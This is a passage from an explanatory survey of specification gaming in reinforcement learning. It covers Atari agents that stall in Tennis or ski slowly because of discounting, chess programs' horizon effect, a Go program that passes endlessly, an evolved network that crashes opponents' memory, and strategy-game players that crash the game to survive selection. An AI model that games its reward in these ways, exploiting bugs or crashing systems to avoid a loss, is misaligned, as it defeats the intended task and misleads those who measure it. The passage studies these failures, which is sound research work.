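In Pitfall, the agent avoids penalties by standing still, but unlike in Tennis, the game's clock keeps running. The incentive to stall is similar, because random play loses 265 points on average and reaching treasure takes a long series of correct moves past the hazards.

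The newer SARSA agent lost 0.3 points per episode after 10 million frames and none by 100 million. Rainbow also finished on 0. Rainbow-IQN's score fell from 0 at 10 million frames to about −4 at 50 million and −21 at 200 million. The agent had evidently begun to run into hazards again, without collecting enough treasure to make up for the lost points. An agent that stops stalling can therefore score worse, at least for a while.

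Playing can earn many points. The beginner scored over 6,000, and the world record is 114,000. A score of 0 is best only for agents that have not yet found treasure, and an agent that stands still will not find any.

### Getting past zero

A Tennis agent gains from serving only if it wins more than half its points, and it can learn to do that only by playing points that it will mostly lose. In an invented example, an agent starts out winning 5% of points and improves steadily to 50% over 9,000 points of practice. If each point won counts as +1 and each point lost as −1, the agent averages −0.45 per point during practice, or about −4,050 in total. A learner that favors whatever has scored best so far has no incentive to take these losses.

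Stalling also leaves the agent with less useful experience to learn from. DQN and its successors store past experience in a memory and train on samples from it. When the memory is full, new experience replaces the oldest. Five minutes of holding the ball adds 3,600 decisions, so if the memory holds a million decisions, fewer than 300 such episodes would replace every rally stored in it.

The two search programs in the table avoid the problem of practice because they can try a serve in the emulator before making it in the real game. The breadth-first program searched only a third of a second ahead, which was too short to reach the end of a point, so it rated serving no worse than waiting and lost nearly every point. UCT, which spends most of its simulations on the moves that look best so far, could search up to five seconds ahead and scored 2.8 at Tennis and 24.0 at Double Dunk.

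Both programs had the same scoring and the same chance to stall as the learners. Neither had a reason to stall, because one could not foresee losing and the other could find a way to win. An agent has a reason to hold the ball only if it can foresee the loss but not prevent it. This is probably why stronger agents stop stalling. Machado and colleagues note that the best agents of 2017 could sometimes get past the early penalties in games like Tennis.

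In Pitfall, according to the same paper, the only successes until then came from agents with some form of apprenticeship, such as learning from recordings of human play. A recording lets the agent see treasure before it has found any itself. Machado and colleagues also suggest giving agents a motive of their own to keep playing when scoring seems impossible, such as a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Both remedies help the agent discover that playing can be worth more than 0, without making stalling itself less attractive.

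### Breakout, where waiting gains nothing

The idle agents in Breakout have not learned to press the fire button. Waiting does not spare them a penalty, and even a player that never reacts to the ball does better by launching it. In tests by Bellemare and colleagues, repeating the best single action throughout the game scored 3.0, twice as much as random play and about as much as some of the trained agents.

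Exploration therefore has opposite effects in the two games. A Breakout agent that chooses a random action 1% of the time, with half of those actions including the button, launches the ball after about 200 decisions on average, or about 17 seconds at twelve decisions a second. The agent may then hit a brick and learn to press the button. A Tennis agent that serves by accident usually loses the point and learns not to serve.

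Accidental stalls can still harm training because, as Toromanoff and colleagues report, the idle periods fill the agents' memories with useless experience. They think the problem gets worse when an episode continues after a lost life, because in many games the agent has to press the button again each time. Offering all 18 actions probably makes it worse too, since the agent has more to try. They don't regard this as a fault in the environment, because a general agent should be able to learn how to start a game.

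### Time limits and stalling penalties

The five-minute rule that Toromanoff and colleagues proposed saves computing time by cutting the episodes of a Tennis agent that never serves from 108,000 frames, under a 30-minute cap, to 18,000. The agent still has as much reason to stall, and Toromanoff and colleagues did not expect the rule to stop it. They argued that because agents do nothing in Tennis even with a cap, Tennis did not justify keeping a cap that distorted scores in other games.

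A penalty at the five-minute mark would not help much either, because discounting would shrink it to almost nothing, as with the distant loss in the pause game. The penalty would have to come within seconds to have an effect.

Black, Terry and Santos (2020), in *Multiplayer Support for the Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced a penalty for stalling when they extended the environment to games with two or more players. They identified four games in which one player can hold up play indefinitely by not acting: Double Dunk, Tennis, and the board games Othello and Video Checkers. A player who stalls in these games for several hundred frames (several seconds) loses the game and receives the corresponding negative reward.

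Making a player forfeit when the timer runs out removes the incentive to stall in the board games, because a player who is about to lose gets the same result by stalling as by playing on, apart from a short delay. In Tennis the effect depends on the size of the penalty. If the penalty for forfeiting is 1 point, an agent that expects to lose 20 points by playing would do better to let the timer run out, which would amount to resigning. If the penalty is as large as losing every point, the agent should play.

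The Farama Foundation's documentation for the multiplayer version of *Tennis* describes a different rule. A player who doesn't serve within three seconds of receiving the ball loses 1 point, and the timer restarts. A player who held the ball for five minutes would lose 100 points, compared with 24 for losing every point of a set. Under this rule, serving has an expected reward of 2p − 1, where p is the agent's chance of winning the point, and stalling has a reward of −1, so serving is better for any agent with some chance of winning the point. Even an agent that wins only 5% of its points loses an average of 0.9 by serving, compared with 1 by letting the timer run out. It can still delay each serve for almost three seconds without a penalty.

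The Farama Foundation points out that under this rule, the opponent gains nothing when a player is penalized, so one player's losses no longer equal the other's gains. It is unclear whether the current version still applies the rule, because the version history lists "No action timer" for an update after the original release.

Black and colleagues trained agents on the multiplayer games by having them play against themselves, then tested them against opponents that acted at random. The Tennis agent quickly moved to the best place for receiving a basic serve and stayed there. It was hardly more active than an agent that refuses to serve, but it was in a position to return the ball.

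## Atari Skiing and the gain from delaying a penalty

No action stops the clock in the Atari game Skiing, unlike in Tennis, where an agent can stop the game by not serving. The Skiing agent loses reward at every step. Because of the discount factor, however, an agent that expects a penalty at the finish can still have a reason to take longer getting there.

### How Skiing charges for time and missed gates

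The agent steers a skier downhill through gates, each marked by two flags. It can steer right or left, or do nothing. According to the Farama Foundation, the reward is based only on seconds, which count against the agent. A missed gate adds more seconds.

Wang and Ueda (2021) explain in *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* that Skiing penalizes the agent for elapsed time at every step but adds the five-second penalty for each missed gate only at the finish. An agent that misses the first gate therefore gets no feedback about the miss until the run ends.

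In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) give the time penalty as between 3 and 7 points per step. They call these points seconds, but a step of four frames lasts only a fifteenth of a second, so a point is presumably a hundredth of a second. The penalty would then be about 6.7 points for each step and 500 for a missed gate.

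These penalties fit the known scores. Wang and Ueda say a near-optimal run takes about 500 steps, which would lose about 3,300 points, and they give the optimal score as −3,272. A random player takes about 1,300 steps, losing about 8,700 points, and scores −17,098. The remaining 8,400 points correspond to about 17 missed gates.

### An explanation for slow runs

Wang and Ueda argue that an agent with a small discount factor prefers a longer run because the penalty at the finish then comes later and counts for less. With γ = 0.998, a penalty 500 steps away keeps 37% of its weight, and one 1,300 steps away keeps 7%. At 4,500 steps, the length Wang and Ueda give for a run in which the player slows down significantly, it keeps about 0.01%. Slowing down therefore also makes learning harder, because it weakens the signal that could teach the agent to pass the gates. The agent would need a larger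 discount factor to recover that signal.

Wang and Ueda offer this explanation without measuring the effect. They say a large discount factor helped their agent on Skiing, but they do not report how long runs lasted under different discount factors. The argument can still be checked on paper.

### When delay pays

Suppose the agent pays a cost c at each of T steps and then a penalty P at the finish. Its return is

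G(T) = −c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1)) − γ^T P

If it takes one more step, it pays an extra γ^T c, and the penalty shrinks from γ^T P to γ^(T+1) P. The change in the return is

G(T + 1) − G(T) = γ^T((1 − γ)P − c)

Since γ^T is positive, delaying the penalty by one step increases the agent's return exactly when (1 − γ)P is greater than c. Here (1 − γ)P is the reduction in the penalty from discounting it by one more step, and c is the reward the agent loses by taking that step.

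Suppose P = 100 and c = 0.5. With γ = 0.99, delaying by one step reduces the discounted penalty by 1 and loses 0.5 for the extra step, so the agent gains by delaying. With γ = 0.998, the reduction is only 0.2 and the loss is still 0.5, so the agent should finish at once. The reduction and the loss are equal at γ = 0.995. The table lists the return for several lengths of delay.

| Steps before the penalty | γ = 1 | γ = 0.998 | γ = 0.99 |
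|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| 100 | −150 | −127.2 | −68.3 |
| 500 | −350 | −194.9 | −50.3 |
| Never finishes | no lower limit | −250 | −50 |

Whether another step of delay is worthwhile does not depend on how many steps the agent has already taken. If one extra step is worthwhile, so is the next, and the best policy is never to finish. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.5 on every step forever gives a discounted return of −50, which is better than the −100 from taking a penalty of 100 now.

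The same calculation works with Skiing's actual values, where c is about 6.7 and P is 500 for each missed gate. With γ = 0.99, an agent gains by delaying if it has missed two or more gates. With γ = 0.998, it must have missed at least seven. A random player misses about 17, so a beginner would still gain by staying on the slope at this larger discount factor. With γ = 0.9998, an agent would have to miss 67 gates before it gained by delaying. This supports Wang and Ueda's claim that 0.998, whose horizon roughly matches the length of a good run, may still be too small for learning.

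The calculation depends on when the agent receives the penalties, and descriptions of the game differ on this. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, say that the whole reward comes at the end, and *HackAtari* (2024) also describes a combined score after each episode. If that were right, discounting would also shrink the time penalty as the end of the episode moved further away, and with γ = 0.99 even a skier that had passed every gate would gain by delaying. Delfosse and colleagues agree with Wang and Ueda that the agent is penalised at every step, but describe a final reward for gates passed instead of a penalty for gates missed. Discounting would give the agent a reason to hurry towards such a reward. The Farama Foundation's description supports a penalty for missed gates.

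### What the condition requires

Discounting alone can therefore give an agent an incentive to postpone a certain loss. This can happen without a freezing action or a reward for survival, and even when every step of the delay is penalized. In the pause game, where c was zero, any discount factor below 1 made it worthwhile to delay a losing serve.

Without discounting (γ = 1), this motive disappears, because an extra step subtracts c from the return and leaves the penalty as large as before. An undiscounted agent could still gain if a time cap ended the run before the penalty was due, but only if it lost fewer points by waiting for the cap than it would from the penalty. In Skiing, an agent loses about 30,000 points by spending five minutes on the slope, compared with 8,500 for missing 17 gates.

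Unlike a weak Tennis agent that never serves, a skier that delays ends up with a worse score, because experimenters add up the points without discounting. A hundred extra steps lower its score by about 670 points, however the training algorithm discounts them. The fault lies in a setting of the learning algorithm, since the game's own scoring penalizes delay.

Skill also removes the motive to delay, because an agent that passes every gate has no penalty to postpone and should always finish quickly. But an unskilled agent with a small discount factor has little reason to learn to pass the gates. At γ = 0.99, a 500-point penalty 500 steps ahead is discounted to about 3.3 points, or half of what the agent loses on a single step.

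### What the scores show

Wang and Ueda set their discount factor to about 0.9998. Their algorithm, C-DQN, is a version of DQN that they designed to remain stable with discount factors so close to 1. It averaged −3,697 on Skiing over three training runs, which was better than an average human player's −4,337 and the best result on the game at the time. Ordinary DQN scored −29,751 with the same settings.

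The DQN result shows that a slow run is poor evidence of an incentive to delay. If the score consists entirely of time, the skier spent about five minutes on the slope, yet at γ = 0.9998 delaying did not improve the discounted return. A more likely cause of the slow run is DQN's training, which Wang and Ueda report was unstable or diverged on the difficult games they tried.

Delfosse and colleagues also obtained ambiguous results. They trained agents with γ = 0.99, which is low enough that delaying the finish increases the discounted return after two missed gates. These agents averaged −23,004 over three training runs, worse than random play. But another set of agents scored −22,983 even though their training gave them no motive to delay. Their rewards were clipped to between −1 and 1, a common practice on Atari, so every step gave a reward of −1, including the last, however many gates the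 skier had missed.

Discounting may still explain why the clipped agents were slow, because it leaves little to gain from finishing sooner. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of −1 per step, a 500-step run has a return of −99.3 and a 4,500-step run has a return of −100. From the top of the slope, finishing nine times sooner improves the return by less than 1%, which a learning algorithm could easily miss.

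Agents trained with clipped rewards do not always ski slowly. Rainbow, which also clips rewards, scored −12,958 in the results that Wang and Ueda cite. A fast run that missed about 19 gates would score roughly that, and an agent trained this way should aim for speed because passing gates adds nothing to its clipped reward.

None of these papers reports a direct test, which would train one algorithm with several discount factors, without clipping, and record the length of each run and the number of missed gates. It could also record where the skier loses time. If T in the formula is the number of steps left before the finish, the gain from delay is largest just before the line. For a skier with 17 missed gates and γ = 0.99, waiting one step gains about 78 points just before the line but about half a point at the top of a 500-step run. An agent that slows down because of discounting should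 therefore do so mostly near the end.

### Making the penalty count

Wang and Ueda kept the penalty where it was and used a discount factor large enough for the agent to take it into account. Agent57, built by Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, adjusts its discount factor during training, choosing from values between 0.99 and 0.9999. It was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 standard Atari games, and scored −4,203 on Skiing. Wang and Ueda's C-DQN scored higher with less than 0.1% of the computation, but they concede that the comparison is unfair because they tuned their settings to give a discount factor that suited Skiing.

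Another option is to move the penalty earlier. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, trained a model to predict each reward from earlier moments in the same run. The model estimates how much each moment contributed to a later reward, and the agent receives that estimate immediately. On Skiing, the method worked best when the agent learned only from these estimates and ignored the game's own rewards. The agent reached human level in under 1.5 billion steps, compared with 43.5 billion for Agent57's best run. The same agent failed to learn without the estimates.

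If the model is accurate, the agent is penalised close to the moment it misses a gate, and finishing later no longer reduces that penalty. But Raposo and colleagues did not look for delaying behaviour, so their success mainly shows that the late penalty hindered learning. Their results also varied considerably between training runs, and their main graph shows only the four best runs.

### The skier that stopped between the flags

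Delfosse and colleagues tried to teach their Skiing agent about the gates by adding a reward during the run. Their agents, called SCoBots, work from a list of the objects on the screen and the relations between them, such as the distance from the skier to a flag, so it is easy to write a reward in those terms. They first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to each of the next two flags, to encourage the agent to pass between them. The agent learned to stop between the flags and stay there.

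An agent rewarded for being in a good position receives the reward again at every step it stays there. Suppose that a skier received 10 points for each step spent between the flags and lost 6.7 points per step for time. Standing still there would gain the skier 3.3 points per step for as long as the run lasted, and skiing on towards the next gate would forfeit some of those points. This agent would have a reason to stop even without discounting or a penalty at the finish. It resembles the simulated walker that stood still for its bonus more than a skier delaying a penalty.

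Delfosse and colleagues corrected the behaviour by adding a second reward for downhill speed, which is zero for a skier that stands still. In the main part of their paper, they describe the flag reward differently, as a reward for the change in distance from one step to the next, which would also give a stationary skier nothing. Agents with the extra rewards averaged −6,530, compared with −23,004 for those without. On the usual Atari scale, this is 83% of the human level, although Delfosse and colleagues say that it reaches human scores.

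Other researchers have also replaced Skiing's reward during training. *HackAtari* proposes changing the reward in stages, so that the agent learns to ski downhill before it has to deal with the gates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses a training reward that adds the skier's orientation to its speed, with a bonus of 100,000 whenever the game's score counter changes. Its final tests use the original reward, so a skier that collected the training reward without getting down the hill would score badly.

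## Delaying moves, endless passing and crashed opponents in board and strategy games

Chess programs were delaying losses decades before a program paused Tetris. A program that looks a fixed number of moves ahead may give away pieces to push a larger loss past the last move it examines. Berliner (1973) called this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. Unlike pausing Tetris, delaying moves don't stop the game, so the program still suffers the loss a few moves later and has usually made it worse.

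### A loss just out of view

Chess programs of the early 1970s typically searched about five ply ahead, where one ply is one move by one side, then scored the position reached, mostly by counting the pieces. Anything the score missed had no influence on the choice of move. According to Berliner's doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), which expands on the earlier paper, researchers had seen the resulting mistakes since 1952.

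The thesis gives an example with a search of three ply. A black pawn is attacking White's bishop. The bishop can retreat, but Black can then advance a second pawn and trap it. The program searches the retreat, the pawn's advance and any third move, after which Black can capture the bishop. It scores this as a loss of 3 points, the usual value of a bishop.

The program then considers advancing a pawn to attack a black knight. If Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight and the two sides are level, so Black does better to take the pawn. White then retreats the bishop. This line also ends at the three-ply limit, one ply before Black traps the bishop, and Black has no immediate capture that wins it. The program expects to lose only 1 point, so it gives up the pawn.

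On White's next turn, the bishop is still in trouble. White can now trade a rook for a bishop, losing 2 points, and then retreat its own bishop, which again looks safe. By the time Black captures the bishop, White has lost about 6 points instead of 3. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, going from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

A search horizon works like an extreme form of discounting. In Skiing, each step of delay slightly reduces the weight of the penalty at the finish, whereas this chess program counts a loss in full if it comes within the search and ignores it if it comes later. The program therefore rates a delaying move as worthwhile whenever the move gives up less than the loss it pushes past the horizon. It makes the same comparison on the next turn, and can go on giving up material until no such moves remain.

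The same search limit can make a program hurry. In another of Berliner's positions, White can force a pawn through to become a queen, but has to make two quiet bishop moves first. A three-ply search is too shallow to reach the new queen by that route. It does find that pushing the pawn immediately wins a knight in exchange for the pawn, so the program does that and leaves itself a much harder win. Berliner called this the positive horizon effect and the delays the negative one. Since the same flaw causes both, a program's delaying moves aren't evidence that it generally prefers longer games.

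### Searching until the position is quiet

The standard remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth until the position is quiet, meaning no capture is about to change the piece count. Without it, a program might take a defended rook with its queen and stop searching before the opponent takes the queen.

The program in the bishop example already had a quiescence search, but it followed only captures, so it missed the pawn advance that trapped the bishop. A search that followed every threat would miss less but have far more moves to examine.

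Richard Greenblatt, who wrote a leading chess program of the 1960s, also had it search each new best line two ply deeper to check that the advantage was still there. In the bishop example, this would show that the pawn could still trap the bishop. But Berliner pointed out that two extra ply expose only threats that take one move to carry out, so the program would still miss a threat that takes two. Berliner's own program, CAPS-II, applied the same rules throughout the search, so there was no boundary beyond which it could push a loss. To keep the search manageable, it considered only 1.5 to 3 moves per position on average. It regularly searched to ten ply and solved some deep problems that other programs could not, but it didn't play a good complete game.

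Programmers also extend the search after a check, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. A check is a convenient delaying move because the opponent has to respond, which uses up two ply of search depth. The wiki quotes the computer scientist Tony Marsland, who in 1992 still described the horizon effect as an unresolved defect.

Home chess computers of the 1980s could throw away won games by sacrificing pawns to put off losing a piece. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020), a translation of a 1983 magazine article, shows an endgame that Black wins easily by giving up a rook. Many programs tried to save the rook by putting four pawns, one at a time, in the path of White's bishop. White took all four and then had a draw. Friedel also showed how a person could exploit this behavior. In another position, White was losing but could capture a trapped knight. White left the knight where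 it was, and the computer, a CC Sensory 9, gave up two pawns to delay its capture, which allowed White to draw.

Faster computers and better search have largely eliminated such short delays. When Friedel set a modern engine to play the first position with a thousandth of a second per move, it still won. Any search that stops before the end of the game has a horizon, but a modern engine's is usually too far away for a few wasted pawns to push a bad outcome beyond it.

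### Long losses by design

Modern chess engines are still programmed to delay defeat. In Friedel's rook endgame, a current engine finds that one pawn move leads to checkmate in 14 moves and another to checkmate in 15. Engines commonly score a forced mate as a large number minus its distance in ply. If that number is 10,000, a mate in 14 moves (27 ply) is worth 9,973 to the winner and a mate in 15 moves (29 ply) is worth 9,971, so the winner chooses the shorter route. The loser's scores are negative, and −9,971 is better than −9,973, so the loser chooses the longer one.

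Without this preference, an engine would score all winning moves the same and could move its pieces back and forth in a won position without ever giving mate. When the engine is losing, a longer game gives its opponent more chances to make a mistake.

Endgame tables apply the same idea to positions with only a few pieces, for which computers have worked out every continuation. Some tables list the number of moves to mate, so an engine that consults them in a lost position delays mate as long as possible. Others list the number of moves to the next capture or pawn move, which is enough to make progress but doesn't always give the shortest mate.

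Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, uses a neural network to estimate its chances of winning. In an easily won position, dozens of moves may have almost the same estimate, and the engine could keep choosing among them without getting closer to a win. Its developers added an estimate of how many moves remain, which the engine can use to prefer shorter games when it is winning and longer ones when it is losing.

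A discount factor below 1 would similarly favor late losses over early ones. In Skiing this preference was a side effect of a training setting, but chess programmers want it. A slow defeat in chess is therefore not specification gaming, although a spectator might describe it the same way as the paused Tetris game.

### Rules against endless play

Chess has rules that stop players from delaying forever. A player can claim a draw when the same position has occurred three times, or when each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. These rules also help a losing player who can invoke them. If a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, a draw is worth 0, the same as pausing in the pause game. A player who is about to lose but can keep giving check should do so until the position repeats, as strong human players do. A winning opponent will avoid the repetition if possible.

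Some engines can adjust this incentive with a setting called contempt, which scores a draw as slightly worse than an even position. If a draw counts as −0.2, the engine will avoid a repetition when it scores playing on at −0.1, but accept one when it scores playing on at −0.5.

The board game Go, in which players take turns placing stones to surround territory, forbids repeating positions. The developer p3achyjr notes that most Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, use positional superko, under which no position may occur twice. A player may also pass instead of placing a stone. A pass leaves the board unchanged, so superko has to make an exception for it, and passing needs its own rule.

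Under that rule, the game ends when both players pass in succession. The British Go Association's flowchart uses a counter that goes up by one with each pass and resets to zero when someone plays a stone. Play stops when the counter reaches two, but can resume if the players disagree about which stones are dead. In computer Go, where the program scores the board as it stands, two passes simply end the game.

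Together, the two rules guarantee that a game finishes, because the board has a finite number of positions and the players can pass at most once between stones. But there are so many positions that the guarantee has little practical value, so programmers usually also limit the number of moves. Whether the losing side gains by reaching the limit depends on how the program scores an unfinished game.

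### The Go program that passed

*Specification Gaming Examples* lists a reimplementation of AlphaGo that "learns to pass forever if passing is an allowed move". AlphaGo is the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The entry, submitted anonymously, credits a 2019 talk by the data scientist Xuanyi Chew, *A Funny Thing Happened On The Way to Reimplementing AlphaGo in Go*, but the slides date from September 2018 (Chew, 2018). Chew and three others wrote the program in the Go programming language, which is the second "Go" in the title.

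The text of the slides explains the method but doesn't mention passing. The list also links to a recording of the talk, which is presumably the source of the claim. The entry doesn't include the board size, the number of training games, any results, or whether the program was losing when it passed.

The method is reinforcement learning. A neural network takes the board position as input and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses these numbers to choose which moves to examine, and the program plays games against itself. It then trains the network on those games, tests the new version against the old one and repeats. In the abstract for the talk, Chew says the group worked in its spare time and under constraints that led it to develop ways to speed up training.

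Gorgonia's *agogo* (2018), the public version of the program, includes complete training settings for tic-tac-toe but not for Go. The settings specify five rounds of training with 50 games of self-play in each, and allow the search 1,000 simulations per move. Two more settings, "DontPreferPass" and "DumbPass", concern passing, even though ordinary tic-tac-toe has no passes. The documentation on pkg.go.dev (2021), a site for packages in the Go programming language, lists both without explaining them. They could be a response to the endless passing, but Leela Zero, an older Go program, also has an option called "dumbpass", so Chew's group may have copied the idea.

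Whether the program could pass forever depends on how it applied the rule about two passes. pkg.go.dev's *围碁* (2021) documents the part of the program that handles Go. It lists functions that count passes, check for repeated positions and report whether the game has ended, but doesn't explain how they work together.

If the program followed the usual rule that two consecutive passes end the game, two copies that always passed would finish every game after two moves. If only one copy passed, the other could keep placing stones and win. So unlike the pause button in Tetris, a pass in Go doesn't let a losing player freeze the game. Endless passing requires both players to pass and a program that either doesn't end the game when they do or starts a new one in which they pass again.

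Go's scoring gives White, but not Black, a reason to pass early. *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, a 2026 lecture, explains that Go programs normally score each player by counting their stones on the board and the empty points that only their stones can reach. White usually receives about seven extra points because Black moves first. If Black passes on an empty board, White can pass too and win by those seven points. But if Black places a single stone and both players then pass, Black controls the entire board, so Black should play and White should answer.

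Self-play could still teach a program to pass too much. At the start of training, the network can't judge an ordinary position, but a search that tries a second pass in a row reaches the end of the game and gets a definite result. When that result is a win, the network learns to pass more often, and the next round of games contains more passes. This is correct where passing wins, but a network with little training might also pass where passing loses. No published experiment tests this explanation on Chew's program. If the explanation is right, the program passed because passing was the first thing it learned to associate with winning, not because it was avoiding defeat.

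The entry's wording implies that the behaviour disappeared when the programmers removed passing from the allowed moves. Removing passing would do more harm in Go than removing the pause button does in Tetris, because a Go player who can't pass near the end of a game has to fill in their own territory and eventually destroys their own safe groups of stones. A common compromise is to forbid passing until only harmful moves remain.

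### A winning move that nobody could store

In 1997 a graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin held a tournament for programs playing five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. According to Lehman and colleagues, one entry, an evolved neural network, often won by placing its first mark extremely far away. The opposing programs expanded their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match.

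Most programs choose from squares near the existing marks, but this network could choose distant ones because it produced coordinates through exponential units, whose output grows very quickly. With an ordinary exponential function, an input of 7 gives a coordinate of about 1,100, and an input of 14 gives about 1.2 million. If an opponent used one byte per square, a board 100,000 squares wide and 100,000 high would take up 10 billion bytes, far more memory than a personal computer had at the time.

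This behavior could evolve through selection on match results alone. Networks that happened to produce large coordinates won more often and so left more descendants, even though nothing in the networks represented the opponent's memory. The forfeits were real wins under the tournament's rules. These networks avoided any loss they might have suffered in a normal game by ending the match almost immediately rather than prolonging it.

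A reinforcement learning agent that chose coordinates the same way could probably learn this trick easily, because a single action leads to a reward almost at once. An agent that chose only among nearby squares could never discover it. The opponents had a simple defence available. They could store a list of the marks instead of the whole board, so that memory use would depend on the number of moves and not on the distance between them.

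### Crashing the game to survive selection

A losing player can also benefit if the game breaks before anyone records the result. Salge, Lipski and colleagues (2008) found this in *Using Genetically Optimized Artificial Intelligence to improve Gameplaying Fun for Strategical Games*, where they used evolved players to test *Rise of Atlantis*, a turn-based strategy game in which players gather resources, hire troops and fight.

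Salge and colleagues started with 128 players whose parameters, or genes, were random. Pairs of players fought matches, and the software deleted each loser until 32 players remained. It then combined the genes of randomly chosen survivors and changed about one gene in each new player. After roughly 24 hours, several players had developed ways to crash the game. The researchers explain that crashing helped because losers were more likely to be deleted.

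An invented example shows how large the advantage could be, assuming that a crash deletes neither player. A weak player that wins 30% of its matches has a 9% chance of surviving two. If it also crashes half of its matches before they finish, its chance of surviving each match rises to 65% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3), and its chance of surviving two rises to 42%. An average player that never crashes the game survives two matches 25% of the time, so the weak player would soon have more descendants.

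The most elaborate crash began with a starving hero, a character who can hire troops. Hunger made the hero less effective, and a less effective hero hired fewer people, so a hero close to death could hire a troop of zero people. When that troop lost a person, its size became −1. The game removed a troop only when its size fell to exactly zero, so this one could not die. Such troops, which Salge and colleagues called zombies, crashed the game when it tried to simulate a battle.

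The zombies also produced food and gold every turn. A normal troop uses one unit of each per person, so a troop of −1 people presumably used a negative amount. This makes the evolutionary explanation less certain, because selection could have favoured zombies for the food and gold, with the crashes as a side effect. The explanation is more plausible for the other crashes, for which Salge and colleagues describe no further benefit. They don't report how often each player crashed the game or what happened once they fixed the bug.

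A reinforcement learning agent would have the same incentive if a crash gave a reward of 0 and a loss gave −1, but it might have more trouble finding the zombies. A gene that makes a player stingy with food affects every turn, whereas an agent that explores by choosing random actions would have to withhold food many times in a row. If it withheld food with probability one half each turn, it would starve a hero for ten turns in about one of every 1,024 attempts, and it would still have to hire a troop at the right moment.

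These players did what the researchers had hoped, since the project was meant to find faults in the game. Human testers would probably have missed the zombies, because people tend to feed their heroes. The simplest of the three types of player, in which each unit acted on drives such as hunger and fear, found the most bugs, mainly because it could play more games in the same time.

### The missing hockey player

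*Specification Gaming Examples* says that Murphy's program, which paused Tetris, also used a bug in an ice hockey game when it was about to lose. The bug made an opposing player disappear, which forced a draw, according to the entry, which cites one of Murphy's videos. The entry doesn't explain why the missing player led to a draw, so it is unclear whether the match finished level or could no longer continue.

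As in Tetris, the program was about to lose on the score, but its objective was to raise numbers in memory that had risen in the human recording. If the opponent had scored in that recording, the program might have counted further goals by the opponent as progress. The bug more likely let some other counter keep rising, or prevented the end of the match from resetting the counters.

The program selected among sequences of button presses within a single match, whereas *Rise of Atlantis* selected among whole players over many matches. The program could therefore find the disappearing player without any training.

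## Rewards that favour carrying on and rewards that favour ending early

An agent that avoided the end of a game for its own sake would do so under any scoring, but an agent that only follows its reward should behave differently when the scoring changes. Suppose each press of "pause" in the pause game gives a reward of c instead of 0, and γ is 0.99. Pausing forever is then worth c/(1 − γ), or 100c. If c is +0.02, pausing forever is worth +2, twice the value of a win, so even a player that never misses should leave the game paused. If c is −0.02, it is worth −2, which is worse than a certain loss, so even a player that always misses should serve at once.

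Researchers have trained agents under both kinds of reward. Most were not trying to answer this question, but some imitation learning experiments come close to a controlled test of it.

### Agents that gain by carrying on

A simulated robot arm, built in the Unity game engine, was supposed to throw a pancake from its pan onto a plate. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, it learned to throw the pancake as high as it could, keeping the pancake off the ground for longer. If the reward grows with time off the ground, a higher throw earns more, even if dropping the pancake carries no penalty. In later training, the robot learned to land the pancake on a plate, first in a fixed place and then up to 1.2 metres away.

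The score loops that Toromanoff and colleagues found in five Atari games work in a similar way, except that the agent gains points instead of time. In Bank Heist, the agent found its loop quickly, spent the rest of its training on it, and never reached a good score.

Toromanoff and colleagues discuss two other weaknesses that would make it hard for these agents to leave a loop. One is poor exploration, as when their Kangaroo agent collected easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the second. The other is reward clipping, which makes a large reward count for no more than a small one. In Bowling, ten strikes in a row bring a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares and knock the pins down one by one.

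Clipping can make an agent favour a loop of small bonuses over a much larger prize. Suppose an agent can collect a 10-point bonus every 50 steps indefinitely, or leave the loop for a 1,000-point prize 100 steps away. With γ = 0.99 and no clipping, the loop is worth about 15 points and the prize about 366, so the agent should leave. With clipping, each reward counts as 1, so the loop is worth about 1.5 and the prize about 0.37, and the agent should stay.

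*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a similar failure in NetHack, a dungeon game whose ultimate achievement is called Ascension. Researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon. The agents raised their scores and neglected Ascension.

These agents had a reason to carry on even when they were not losing, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would respond to a defeat.

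### Dying for points in Q\*bert

The Q\*bert agent that lures an enemy off the platform also carries on for as long as it can, by repeatedly jumping to its death. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a bug that prevents the agent from losing a life. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, who trained the agent, say in *Back to Basics* (2018) that it does lose a life when it jumps, but that killing the enemy earns enough points for an extra life. Each cycle therefore leaves the agent with the same number of lives and a higher score.

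Chrabaszcz and colleagues found a bug in Q\*bert, but a different agent exploited it. That agent finished the first level and then jumped apparently at random while the platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million. The trick was unreliable, and the same network scored low in 22 of 30 test games.

The researchers used an evolution strategy, which makes 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network. Each copy plays a game, and the next network is a weighted average of the best 50. This method compares total scores for whole games and needs no discount factor. A death therefore matters only through the points the agent gains or misses because of it.

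The rules for ending an episode mattered too. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let each episode continue after a lost life so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that some well-known Atari agents, including the original DQN and Rainbow, trained under a rule that ended the episode at the first lost life. Under that rule, an agent that jumped off the platform would get no further reward in that episode, so the cycle could never begin.

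The Q\*bert agent gives up a life because doing so lets it continue scoring, so it is neither avoiding death nor trying to end the game.

### When the reward comes from a classifier

In games like these, it is hard to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the game. Imitation learning makes this easier because researchers choose the reward formula and can change its sign without changing the task.

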